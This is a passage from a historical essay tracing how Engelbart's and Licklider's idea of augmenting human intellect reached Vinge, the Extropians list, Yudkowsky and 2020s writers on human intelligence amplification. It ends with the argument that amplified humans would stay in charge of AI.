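Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the full text of his NASA paper, lists thirty sources, but none by Ashby, Licklider or Engelbart. Nine are fiction, including two by Vinge himself. The rest include Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines and books by Moravec, Minsky and Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom. Engelbart had also cited Good, but the paper he cited was from 1958 and is not on Vinge's list. Good had not yet written the 1965 paper when Engelbart finished his report.

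In the part of his paper about intelligence amplification, Vinge cited seven works: two books on biology, a report on interactive evolution by computer, an article on electrodes for nerves, and three works of science fiction. None comes from the study of human-computer interaction, although most of the projects he proposed belong to that field.

Vinge was careful to give credit, so he would probably have named Engelbart if he had been working from the 1962 report. He credited the writer Charles Platt for a remark made in private. He also credited Good with a moral rule that Vinge remembered hearing about in the 1960s, although he couldn't find where Good had published it and asked readers for help.

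Vinge also presented the term as his own choice. "I call this contrasting approach Intelligence Amplification", he wrote, without mentioning that anyone had used the phrase before. He added that most developers of IA did not recognise it for what it was. Engelbart had accepted that name for his work in 1962, but Vinge's remark could still fairly apply to him, since he had not recognised the work as a path to the Singularity.

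Vinge had probably heard of Engelbart, since he worked in a university department of mathematical sciences and wrote knowledgeably about computers. The missing citations do not rule this out, because people rarely cite the inventor of something they use every day, but they do make it unlikely that he consciously built his argument on Engelbart's.

### Borrowed words and borrowed machines

"Intelligence amplification" is the most likely of Vinge's terms to have come from the older tradition, because "amplification" is an unusual word to apply to intelligence. But Vinge could have picked it up without reading Ashby. People were already joking about intelligence amplifiers when Engelbart was writing his report, so the phrase had been in use for three decades by the time Vinge used it.

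"Symbiosis" is a weaker clue. Vinge suggested a "human/computer symbiosis in art", which sounds like Licklider, whose paper was not hard to find because the Systems Research Center in California had reprinted it after his death in 1990. But the word could also have come from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who was famous for her work on symbiosis. Vinge cited her for the view that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit one another, is the great driving force in evolution, and he applied the biology to computers himself.

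Vinge also wrote about "groupware", software for people working together. Engelbart's laboratory had built some of the first groupware, but Vinge described it as "already a very popular commercial pursuit", so he could have learned the word from an advertisement rather than from Engelbart's work.

Vinge's paper uses none of the more peculiar terms of the 1960s, such as H-LAM/T, the strategy of bootstrapping, or the fig tree and its wasp. A shared detail like these would be much better evidence of influence, because two people are unlikely to invent it separately.

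Whether or not the writers of the 1990s had read Licklider's paper, they all owed a great deal to the technology that came out of his programme. The office he founded at ARPA went on to build the Arpanet, from which the Internet grew. Vinge thought that, of all the projects on his list, using the Internet as a joint human and machine tool was advancing fastest and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". The Extropians conducted most of their arguments over the Internet.

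Some of the ideas could easily have arisen independently. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), Dan Clemmensen, who debated the Singularity on the Extropians list, divided the work between people and computers much as Licklider had. People would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate and present the results. Clemmensen also shared one of Licklider's practical arguments, that such a partnership did not have to wait for breakthroughs in artificial intelligence.

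But Clemmensen cited nobody from the 1960s and wrote that the division needed "no deep theoretical underpinning". He admitted to knowing little about decision-support software and had looked it up on the search engine AltaVista. He imagined the human partner with a joystick and a microphone, watching data turn into moving scenes like those in the video game *Doom*, whereas Licklider had wanted a desk surface to draw on. Clemmensen more likely came up with the division independently than borrowed it without credit, because computers in 1996 still had many of the strengths and weaknesses that Licklider had noticed in 1960.

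### Engelbart on the Extropians list

In September 1996 Clemmensen came close to reinventing bootstrapping as well. He argued on the list that a software firm using its own tools to develop the next ones was a primitive precursor of a superintelligence. He thought such firms had not set off a runaway process because they did not focus on augmenting themselves and did not integrate their people and machines tightly enough. Hanson replied that such groups "*have* been tried, with poor success". Anders Sandberg, another regular, asked for details.

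Hanson (1996), in *Self-Augmetatation Teams*, answered the next day that he was thinking of Engelbart's team at SRI, "probably the most successful such attempt". He wrote that the team's concentration on augmenting itself gave it an "ingrown focus", and that it struggled to make its tools useful to anyone else. The team insisted that the tools would benefit people who put enough time into them, but other people preferred software that simply showed a page on screen as it would look in print. Hanson thought that Engelbart's ideas had survived better than his tools, and added a link to the Bootstrap Institute's website.

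The exchange confirms that at least one influential Extropian knew Engelbart's strategy well. But Hanson brought it up as a warning, and he did so again in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

It also suggests that other regulars knew less. Clemmensen had described the strategy without naming it, and Sandberg had to ask. But Hanson's first message had named nobody, and Sandberg may have known of Engelbart without making the connection.

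Sandberg's next major statement on the subject came eleven months later. Sandberg, in *Amplifying Cognition*, surveyed ways of improving memory and intelligence for an audience at the Extropy Institute's third conference, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Amplifying Cognition* (2015) places in San Jose on 9 and 10 August 1997. He sorted the methods into four groups:

- *Internal software* includes mnemonics and study skills.
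- *External software* includes databases and programs that suggest relevant documents.
- *External hardware* ranges from paper to computers that people wear.
- *Internal hardware* includes drugs and implants.

The first three groups cover much the same ground as Engelbart's language, artifacts, methodology and training. Sandberg's conclusion also closely resembles Engelbart's thinking. He wrote that many good tools already existed and that people needed better ways to integrate them, so that the tools could eventually amplify one another. He even mentioned chord keyboards, on which a typist presses several keys together, like the keyset that Engelbart's group used with the mouse. Yet his more than forty references do not include Ashby, Licklider or Engelbart, although Hanson had recommended Engelbart to him less than a year before. Many of them concern the effects of drugs on memory.

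By March 2000, Sandberg's large page of links, *Intelligence Amplification*, included Vinge's article, guides to mind-mapping and advice on smart drugs, but no work by Engelbart or Licklider. It did list a paper by Peter Skagestad with "Intelligence Augmentation" in its title, the phrase the Doug Engelbart Institute uses for Engelbart's work, so a reader who followed that link may have read about Engelbart there.

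Keyword searches of the list's public archive find Hanson's post about Engelbart and nothing about Licklider. This is weak evidence that nobody on the list mentioned Licklider, because the search index is incomplete and searches miss misspelled names. Hanson wrote "Englebart", so a search for the correct spelling misses even his post. The public archive also lacks the list's members-only first years. Yudkowsky was horrified to learn this in 1999 and compared the loss to the burning of an ancient library, but More told him to relax, because More had kept practically everything since 1991 or 1992.

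The archive does contain much similar vocabulary. In 1998 Clemmensen expected superintelligence to start as "an augmented human" collaborating with a computer. A year later Lyle Burkhead, another subscriber, told Yudkowsky that he thought "in terms of IA instead of AI". That contrast came most directly from Vinge, whose ideas the list had debated at length the previous September.

### Stewart Brand, Howard Rheingold and the *Whole Earth Review*

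One possible route from Engelbart to Vinge runs through Stewart Brand, who operated a camera in Menlo Park during the 1968 demonstration. That year Brand also founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas that was popular with the counterculture. A later magazine from the same group, the *Whole Earth Review*, printed Vinge's paper in its Winter 1993 issue.

The magazine could not have been Vinge's source, because he presented the paper in March, months before the magazine published it. Its editors did not bring in the older tradition either. "Symbiosis" and "groupware" already appear in the NASA text, and the magazine version adds no reference to Engelbart or Licklider. The *Whole Earth Review* brought Vinge's ideas to readers who may have known Engelbart's, but there is no evidence that Brand or the magazine had introduced Vinge to Engelbart's ideas.

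Howard Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* is a better candidate because it came out eight years before Vinge's talk. Rheingold called the computer a "mind amplifier" and reported Engelbart's complaint that people missed the point, which was what "the amplified minds are able to accomplish". The book gave general readers both Engelbart's programme and the language of amplification. Rheingold also edited the *Whole Earth Review* for a time in the early 1990s.

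He described skills such as reading and writing as "culturally transmitted human software", which is close to Sandberg's "internal software". But comparisons between minds and computers were common by then, and neither Vinge nor Sandberg cited the book.

### The hypertext enthusiasts

A stronger connection runs through people who wanted to build hypertext, text with links that readers can follow. Ted Nelson began working on the idea in 1959, according to the Computer History Museum, and spent decades on Xanadu, a worldwide publishing system that he never completed as planned. Nelson developed his ideas separately from Engelbart, but people who worked on one man's system had good reason to know about the other's.

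Several of them later mattered to the Extropians. Mark Miller, a programmer, helped design Xanadu, and Hanson worked on it in his spare time while he was an AI researcher in California. Drexler wrote about hypertext and, with Miller, about "agoric" computing, in which programs buy and sell computing resources in a market. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes questions about agoric computing, uploading, nanotechnology and the Singularity.

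Drexler devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book on nanotechnology, to hypertext. He hoped society would judge dangerous new technologies better if critics could attach their objections directly to a claim. Bostrom recounts that Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute that same year to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Foresight later sponsored CritSuite, software that let people comment on any web page. Sandberg's Transhuman Page links to both CritSuite and Foresight's essay on "Social Software for the Evolution of Knowledge".

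Drexler's proposal is close to what Engelbart wanted. Engelbart's fictional user, Joe, followed links from a claim to the statements supporting it, and Drexler wanted readers to follow links from a claim to criticisms of it. Engelbart also served on Foresight's advisory board at one time. That is the closest institutional tie between him and this circle, but it does not show who learned what from whom.

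In his 1996 post, Hanson credited Engelbart's team with "the first full hypertext publishing environment". Drexler had also used the phrase "hypertext publishing", in the title of a 1987 paper that Sandberg cited in San Jose. The shared phrase is a small clue that Hanson probably knew of Engelbart through hypertext, well before he argued with anyone about runaway superintelligence.

This connection is harder to extend to Vinge. He cited *Engines of Creation*, so he had very likely come across its chapter on hypertext, but he used the book for its views on how far technology could go and on whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine.

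A shorter chain of people connected Licklider to the later writers. He had taught Minsky, and *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Minsky as a prominent Extropian. Vinge also cited Minsky, but only for the idea from *The Society of Mind* that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably consist of many competent parts. This idea has little to do with people and computers thinking together.

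### Science fiction, cyborgs and smart drugs

Vinge (2005) gave his own account of the idea's origins in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he presented intelligence amplification as a possible "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces. He gave two short stories as examples. One was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (in the magazine *If*, March 1962), which he called the earliest story he knew about amplifying intelligence by linking a brain to a computer. The other was his own "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, March 1966), about a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence.

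These dates are the best evidence that Vinge did not get the central idea from Engelbart. Anderson's story appeared seven months before Engelbart finished his report. Vinge published his own story nearly three years before the San Francisco demonstration, when few people even in computing had paid attention to Engelbart. Vinge, then in his early twenties, had already imagined changing a mind by connecting it to a machine.

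The stories explain only part of what Vinge later included under intelligence amplification. His 1993 account seems to take the brain links from fiction and the rest, such as chess teams, portable computers and better ways to run meetings, from the ordinary computing of his day. Licklider and Engelbart had helped to create that computing, so they probably influenced this part of his account through several intermediate steps.

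Other writers in the circle also drew on fiction. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a guide to enhancing human intelligence called "Algernon's Law". The law holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. Algernon is a laboratory mouse that surgery makes brilliant for a short time in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959). Hanson (1998) asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The first four on his alphabetical list were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin and Damien Broderick, all of whom except Bostrom wrote science fiction.

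Bostrom's history traces the ideas back further. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a society that used genetics to make people healthier and cleverer. Six years later the physicist J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants and about improving minds through psychology and social science. Bostrom's account of the Singularity goes from Ulam's report of von Neumann's remarks to Good and then Vinge, without mentioning Licklider or Engelbart.

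The idea of the cyborg has a similar history. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960, the year of Licklider's paper. They proposed adapting astronauts to space with devices that would regulate their bodies automatically and leave their minds free. Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly injected drugs. In 1997 Sandberg used the word "cyborg" and imagined a wearable computer that chose the right smart drug for the moment, perhaps with an automatic injector. But he compared the injector to existing treatments for diabetes and didn't cite Clynes and Kline. By then "cyborg" was a familiar word, largely because of fiction.

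Timothy Leary, the psychologist who had promoted LSD, may have been closer to the Extropians in spirit. In the 1970s he campaigned for space migration, "intelligence increase" and life extension, all of which the Extropians wanted. The Extropy Institute's interest in smart drugs also comes more from this kind of thinking than from anything Engelbart planned to build. Direct influence is plausible because Leary was well known in California, but similar aims are not enough to establish it.

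### Direct contact after 2000

Engelbart and Vinge both spoke at the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford, Engelbart in 2004 and Vinge in September 2005. By then Vinge's idea was at least twelve years old, or nearly forty counting from his chimpanzee story, so the conferences could not have been its source. They do not seem to have changed his view of its history either. The references for his talk include Good, Moravec, Anderson and two of his own early papers on the web, but still not Engelbart or Licklider.

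### How strong each link is

In the table, "confirmed" means that a citation or surviving message documents the link, or that its history is well established. "Likely" means that several clues point to the link, and "possible" means only that nothing rules it out.

| Channel | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Science fiction to Vinge | Confirmed by his own references in 1993 and 2005 |
| Engelbart to the Extropians through Hanson | Confirmed, as an example of a strategy that had failed |
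| Hypertext enthusiasts to the Extropians | Confirmed for Drexler and Foresight; likely as the way Hanson learned of Engelbart |
| ARPA's networks and interactive computing to all the later writers | Confirmed, as equipment they used |
| Ashby's phrase to Vinge | Likely, but through general use rather than Ashby's papers |
| Licklider's "symbiosis" to Vinge | Possible, with Margulis as an equally good source |
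| Licklider to Vinge through Minsky | Confirmed as a chain of people; unlikely to have carried the idea of partnership |
| Rheingold's book to Vinge or Sandberg | Possible |
| Brand and the *Whole Earth Review* to Vinge | Dropped, because he had already written the paper |
| Clynes and Kline to the Extropians | Confirmed for the word "cyborg"; only possible for their paper |
| Leary to the Extropians | Possible |

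More's private copy of the list's early years is the evidence most likely to change these conclusions. It covers the period just before and after Vinge's talk, when members who had worked on hypertext could have discussed Engelbart without leaving a public record.

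## How augmentation came to mean changing the thinker

The writers of the 1990s often used Engelbart's words but meant different things by them. The word "augmentation" doesn't distinguish where a change takes place or what it is for. The change can be in a person's tools, in habits such as methods and skills, or in the brain, through drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. Its purpose can be to solve problems or to turn the person into something more than human.

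Tools and changes to the brain can each be used either to solve problems or to become superhuman. Someone who drinks coffee before an exam alters the brain for an ordinary purpose, and Vinge thought that the Internet, a tool, might lead to superhuman intelligence. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the purpose of augmentation changed more sharply than where it took place, in tools or in the brain.

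### Vinge's projects, from chess teams to embryos

Vinge introduced intelligence amplification (IA) by contrasting it with building an AI. He wrote that computer networks and human-computer interfaces "seem more mundane than AI, yet they could ...". These are two of the four routes on his opening list. Biology was a separate route, so a pill that made people cleverer would not strictly have counted as IA.

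Vinge counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even offline, "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". In his terms that person is already amplified, but hardly superhuman, since a perfect score on a test written for people may only mean that the test has no harder questions. Engelbart could have accepted the example, because he had used the term amplification for a system that shows more intelligence than an unaided human could.

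Vinge also thought IA was probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI. In humans, nature had already solved the hardest development problems, and building on them should be easier than working out what people are and then making machines that are all of that. He suggested these projects, in this order:

1. People and computers work as a team on problems that programmers usually leave to machines, such as "hillclimbing", the search for a best solution by small improvements. New displays let the human use intuition.
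2. Artists combine their taste with a computer's power to generate images.
3. Teams of a human and a program enter chess tournaments.
4. Portable interfaces free people from sitting in front of a computer.
5. Users of decision-support systems guide the program as well as taking its advice.
6. Local networks make a team more effective than its members.
7. The Internet serves as a combined human and machine tool.
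8. Researchers build composite systems that rely on living things for guidance, or for features that engineers cannot yet build.
9. Artificial limbs connect nerves to silicon.
10. Direct links carry data into the brain, at 100 bits per second for stroke patients and perhaps a million through the optic nerve.
11. Animal embryos develop with their brains connected to simulated neural structures.

After the seventh project, the proposed changes move to the human body. Vinge noted that everything so far suited "contemporary computer science departments", and then turned to biology. But the early biological projects would change a person's thinking little. An artificial limb would connect to the nerves without altering anyone's reasoning, and a slow link to the brain would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. Vinge expected the brain to learn to use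 such a link, so the surgeon might not have to pick the exact neurons.

The fast link is much harder. Engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". A link that adds to the brain's existing paths would be harder still, so Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming. He proposed this only for animals, expected no success in the first years, and thought it might eventually give them extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

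With the embryos, the designer helps determine what kind of mind develops, rather than giving an existing mind something to use. This also weakens Vinge's argument that IA is easier than AI. That argument is strongest when people can attach something useful to a finished brain without understanding the brain in detail, and the fast link shows how quickly that advantage can disappear.

Vinge had already chosen the purpose, so it stays the same throughout the list. He presented even the chess teams as work that might "advance us toward the Singularity along the IA path". Most managers who bought groupware presumably wanted better meetings, but Vinge wanted developers to regard the group as "a combination organism", which would change what counts as the thinker without altering anybody's brain. The group would have its own rules of order to keep it focused and to separate each member's expertise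 from their ego.

Near the end of the paper, he suggested that this might lead to superhuman minds that communicate much faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He wondered whether one could distinguish self from others by the "bandwidth of connection", the rate at which information passes between them. By that test, the speed of a connection might matter more than whether it runs inside or outside the skull.

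### Yudkowsky's "hardware, not software"

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) offered a guide to "neurohacking", which meant improving the mind by changing the brain through surgery and drugs. In the version he updated in February 1999, he described this as "using hardware, not software". He wrote that people had been trying "better ways of thinking" for two and a half thousand years and had "not gotten anywhere". He immediately conceded that science and Socrates counted for quite a bit, but insisted that altering the contents of the mind could not change the rules.

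Algernon's Law holds that any simple enhancement has an evolutionary disadvantage, because evolution would probably have already found any simple mutation that made people much cleverer without one. Clark (1996), in *Algernon's Law ?*, objected within two weeks that evolution had missed some good ideas, such as the wheel. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, quotes another subscriber to the Extropians list, who pointed out that the law doesn't limit how much cleverer a person could become, and only predicts that the enhancement will be bad for the person's genes.

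Yudkowsky did not regard the law as absolute. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* he wrote that his main point was that nobody could expect to "stick an electrode into the brain and get a Power", Vinge's word for a superhuman being. His page also listed ways around the law. Unlike evolution, engineers have computers, can combine changes that would each be harmful alone, and may want things that do nothing for reproduction.

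Yudkowsky's main proposal was to give one mental ability more neurons and others fewer. He guessed that particular emotions activate particular abilities, so that frustration, for example, triggers the search for a better design. Mild, continuous stimulation of an emotion, starting in childhood, might therefore enlarge the corresponding ability. The plan was to start with brain scans, then move to chimpanzees and then to children. The proposal is speculative, with almost no evidence behind it. Its main human example was Yudkowsky, who believed he had been born with such an imbalance, though he admitted that the test scores that first suggested it were "basically useless" as statistics.

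Its stated purpose is more conventional than its method. Yudkowsky wanted these specialists to widen the range of problems that humanity's combined intelligence could solve. Engelbart had the same goal, but Yudkowsky also wrote that the Singularity depended on such work. The page contains good evidence for Engelbart's approach, because the best enhancement Yudkowsky had experienced was a mental habit, the kind of improvement he had just dismissed. He credited half his problem-solving ability to "a few tricks" for noticing when he was rationalising. He hoped that surgery could make the skill automatic, and thought this would add as much to intelligence as everything else on the page together.

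By 1998 Yudkowsky no longer expected enhanced humans to bring about the Singularity themselves. Hal Finney had remarked that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the Singularity seems to come from people joining into a group mind rather than from AI. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that enhancement was "a Slow Horizon". Technology would first have to make people smarter, and those smarter people would then have to improve the technology, whereas an AI could improve itself in one step. His surgical methods also needed years of preparation and worked fully only if they began in infancy. He wrote that a few specialists might write the last lines of the AI's code, "but we will not actually be the Singularity".

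In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) went further and called AI easier to develop than intelligence enhancement. Vinge held the opposite view, but the two men meant different things by enhancing intelligence. Vinge's IA included workstations and the Internet, which were improving every year, while Yudkowsky's enhancement meant operating on infants and waiting for them to grow up. Each man's estimate is more plausible under his own definition.

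The 1999 plan still included better tools. The first useful AI would help programmers find faults in their code, giving them a "codic cortex", a sense for programs comparable to sight. Engelbart had also started with programmers, but he expected them to go on to build better tools for people, whereas Yudkowsky wanted them to build an AI that could redesign itself.

### Chislenko's functional cyborg

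Alexander Chislenko, another regular of the Extropians list, believed that a person extends beyond the skin. In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (1997), he wrote, "I personally identify more with my writings than with bacteria in my stomach". He counted anything that people design on purpose as technology, including language and learned skills. One of his illustrations showed a natural human, but he pointed out that she looked natural only from outside, because her head was full of artificial concepts.

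Alexander Chislenko called a biological system with external technological extensions a functional cyborg, or "fyborg". The Fandom article *Alexander Chislenko* gives contact lenses, hearing aids and mobile phones as everyday examples. Chislenko also described "functional implants", which stay outside the body but improve something it does internally. A thermometer lets people see their own temperature, and a lecturer's notes serve as part of the lecturer's memory. If a filter in someone's glasses briefly highlighted their name on a page, they might not notice the filter, and spotting the name would feel like a natural ability.

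Chislenko thought that external additions would remain the main kind of augmentation for a while, because the body has no convenient sockets for new parts. This is close to Engelbart, who also thought that people in modern society were already considerably augmented. Chislenko's essay begins with notebooks and thermometers but ends with a changed thinker, without requiring a brain implant. In his account, as machines take over the organisation of knowledge, people specialise in judging quality, and "each human is becoming a specialized tool in the automated distributed system". He thought that in the distant future people might alter themselves so often that they lost their identity in any reasonable sense, and the world might look like "crazy functional soup".

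### Writers who kept a broader or older meaning

Other people in the 1990s used the terms more loosely. *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), a page of reading notes, groups early education, Ashby's machines, drugs and genetic tampering under one heading and comments that drugs "don't seem to work (yet)". Sandberg's 1997 survey was also broad, and in May of that year he called it "*very* unlikely" that nootropics, or smart drugs, would have only good effects and no side effects. More's definition of an augment specified the result but not the technology.

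Some computer scientists and philosophers, meanwhile, still understood augmentation as giving people better tools. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360, argued in the mid-1990s for "intelligence amplifying" systems because a person working with a machine could outperform a machine that imitated a mind. The philosopher Peter Skagestad observed in 1993 that the pioneers of personal computing "did not theorize about the essence of the computer" but looked for ways to improve human thinking. Lyons quotes the passage in an essay on Bush and Engelbart.

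The table compares these uses.

| Writer | Where the change takes place | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Engelbart, 1962 | Tools, language, methods and training | Understanding and solving complex problems |
| Vinge, 1993 | Mostly tools and networks, then nerves and brains | Reaching superhuman intelligence |
| Skagestad, 1993 | Tools | Improving human thinking |
| Brooks, mid-1990s | Tools | Solving hard problems better than AI could alone |
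| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Brain | Solving more kinds of problem, and reaching the Singularity |
| Chislenko, 1997 | Anywhere | Growth and competitive efficiency, with no fixed human form at the end |
| Sandberg, 1997 | Tools, habits and brain | Better memory and intelligence |
| More | Any technology, including psychology | Going beyond human limits |

### A notebook, a keyset, a stimulant and an implant

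A well-known thought experiment suggests that something can change the thinker without being inside the skull. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto had a belief about where the museum was before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without hesitation, so they concluded that it does the job of Inga's memory and is part of his mind.

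A main objection, pressed by the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can help a mind think without being part of it. Glasses affect everything a reader sees but do not see anything themselves. Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument depends on the notebook's role, not merely on its connection to Otto. But the notebook's role also differs from that of Inga's memory. If Inga hears that the museum has closed for repairs, she may at once drop her plan to meet a friend there. If Otto has written down such a plan, the entry stays unchanged until he finds it and crosses it out.

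If Clark and Chalmers are right, a new external memory changes the thinker, and Engelbart's laboratory was changing thinkers in the 1960s. If the objection succeeds, Otto's notebook is still a tool, however much he depends on it. Halpin discusses Otto alongside people with smartphones and places such aids in the long history of "man–computer symbiosis". Engelbart didn't need to settle the question because he attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person and tools, whether or not all of it counted as a mind.

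Training poses a different difficulty, because learning any skill physically changes the brain. Engelbart's group used a chord keyset with five keys, which give 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1), enough for the alphabet. Someone who practises for years no longer thinks about their fingers, and their brain has changed, but they still use the keyset only to enter text and commands while the other hand uses the mouse. "In the brain" therefore has to mean a direct intervention, since otherwise it would cover piano lessons as well as neurosurgery.

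A stimulant acts directly on the brain, but it need not create a new kind of thinker. *FAQ*, an essay on small increases in human intelligence, argues that such drugs improve alertness or focus rather than general intelligence, and that increasing the dose beyond a certain point makes things worse. A tired mathematician who takes caffeine may finish a proof sooner, but will probably not understand ideas that were too difficult even when rested. Used this way, the drug serves the purpose Engelbart had in mind.

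Vinge's implant would carry 100 bits per second. A code for the 26 letters and a space needs about five bits per character, so the link could carry 20 characters a second. At six characters per word, including the space, that is 200 words a minute, somewhat faster than ordinary conversation. A typist on the five-key keyset would have to play 20 chords a second to match it. The gain would be enormous for a stroke patient who cannot speak, but the link would add little to what most people can already do by listening and speaking. A link of a million bits per second would have 10,000 times the capacity, and only at that rate would it be reasonable to ask, as Vinge does, whether the person and the machine were still separate.

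The skull is therefore a poor boundary between the thinker and the tools. Otto's notebook may be more closely tied to his thinking than the slow implant is to its user's, and years of using a keyset can change a person more lastingly than a dose of caffeine.

### How far Engelbart had already gone

In Engelbart's own report, improving the tools is hard to separate from changing the thinker. He expected new tools to affect language and thought, and he expected the work done with them to develop the person's "mental structure". He also hoped to design better concepts for people to absorb. He did not know whether developing a mind was more like tending a garden, coaching a basketball team or assembling a machine, but in all three comparisons other people can help to shape the mind.

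Engelbart did not exclude drugs either. Which abilities he counted as "basic", and so not open to redesign, depended on the project. How far a person can extend a finger would be basic, but the finger's speed and coordination would not, because practice improves them. Some projects might rule out long retraining or "undignified behavior", while others might allow years of training, very expensive equipment "or the use of special drugs".

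Engelbart's remark about drugs is a single phrase in a passage on the limits of a study, where he said he was not yet recommending any research. He never proposed a drug, and elsewhere in the report he denied trying to raise native intelligence. But the phrase shows that he did not treat the brain as off limits in principle.

Engelbart had left partly open where the change could take place, and the later writers extended that range. They broke with him over the purpose of the change. He wanted people to understand their problems better, and his 1962 plan did not depend on creating minds that other people could no longer understand. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and tools mattered because they might lead to it. Engelbart could have counted a better way to organise an argument as a success in itself, but for Vinge it would have been only a step towards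 superhuman intelligence.

The new purpose also left less room for methods, training and language, three of Engelbart's four means of augmentation. Vinge's list contains one clear proposal about method, the rules of order for groups. It has no training programme, and for the brain link Vinge relied on people's natural ability to learn. Engelbart had wanted to design the training along with the equipment.

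Yudkowsky dismissed most methods as software. Sandberg and More kept mnemonics, study skills and other techniques, but mainly for individual self-improvement. Shared language almost disappeared from the discussion, although Chislenko noticed the problem it was meant to solve, that experts in different fields could not easily use one another's knowledge because their terms and interests differed. He expected a "semantic transport system" of machines to carry meaning between these experts, whereas Engelbart had wanted people to develop better concepts and symbols themselves.

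### "Human intelligence amplification" in the 2020s

In AI safety, the study of how to prevent disasters from advanced AI, some writers now use "human intelligence amplification" mainly for biological change. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT (2024) calls for many people with abilities seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive does. TsviBT restates Algernon's law and favours choosing or editing the genes of future children. He dismisses nootropics, brain training and brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce", and also rejects large language models as a method.

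The essay ranks tools and methods of thinking low because nobody can see or understand human thinking well enough to share and correct improvements to it. Engelbart had been more optimistic, writing that his work "need not wait upon the understanding of the mental processes". *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a post about a $2–4 million funding round for which TsviBT helps recommend grants, treats software tools as conceivable but says they would have "a large burden of proof to overcome".

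The purpose, however, has moved back towards Engelbart's. TsviBT wants cleverer people to solve the philosophical problems of building powerful AI safely, and sets the limit at seven standard deviations because going further would add unnecessary risk. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) asks whether amplification would raise or lower the risk that AI destroys humanity's future, and expects it to lower the risk. Vinge wanted to use familiar tools to reach superhuman intelligence, while TsviBT proposes a radical change to human biology to help people deal with a particular problem.

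Outside this group the meanings still vary. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses "intelligence augmentation" to mean connecting brains to machines or to laboratory-grown brain tissue, so that people can keep up with AI. Kitamura concludes that added tissue can increase without limit a person's capacity to give genuine consent, whereas a machine cannot. This follows from assuming that the added tissue counts as the user's own brain and the machine does not, which Clark and Chalmers would have disputed. *Position* (2026) sides with Clark and Chalmers and argues that researchers should model AI systems as "integral components of human cognition".

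*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) keeps the tool sense of intelligence amplification, though the definition it credits to Engelbart was his definition of augmenting the intellect. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds a condition he did not state, that genuine amplification also requires the person's own competence to last. In its simulations, a person and an AI could perform well together without genuine amplification.

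## The argument that amplified humans stay in charge

Whether people keep their own competence matters for safety as well as for performance. Many who prefer amplification to AI hope that it will leave humans in control, and they can find support for this in Licklider and Engelbart. No single author sets out the whole argument, but one can assemble it from its parts:

1. In a system of people and machines, people set the goals and the criteria of success.
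2. This stays true as the machines do more of the work.
3. People can still judge the results.
4. An amplified person remains someone whose control other people would welcome.

If these premises are true, amplifying people looks safer than building separate machine minds. Together, the first three mean that people will stay in charge, in that they will set the goals and criteria and accept or reject the result. The last premise is about what those people will be like.

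### Who first called amplification safer

Neither Licklider nor Engelbart offered augmentation as protection against AI. Licklider expected machines to dominate thinking one day and did not describe this as a threat. Engelbart worried that people's problems were outgrowing their ability to deal with them.

Vinge's 1993 paper seems to contain the earliest clear link between amplification and safety. He wrote that he had hoped his discussion of IA would yield "clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". He had hoped so because IA lets people take part in what happens, but he mentioned this only to explain why he had given up the hope.

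In July 1999 some subscribers to the Extropians list defended the human route more firmly. Den Otter called Yudkowsky's plan to build an AI and hope for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Den Otter preferred uploading, or moving a human mind onto a computer, and wanted everyone in the project to upload at the same time. Another subscriber, paul@i2.to (1999), in *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, answered "Exactly!" and claimed to have been promoting IA all along. If so, the idea was older than this exchange, but the list's public archive lacks its first years. Den Otter did not think the human route was safe either, calling it "still far from ideal", and wrote the next day that people should not be so eager to cause a Singularity at all.

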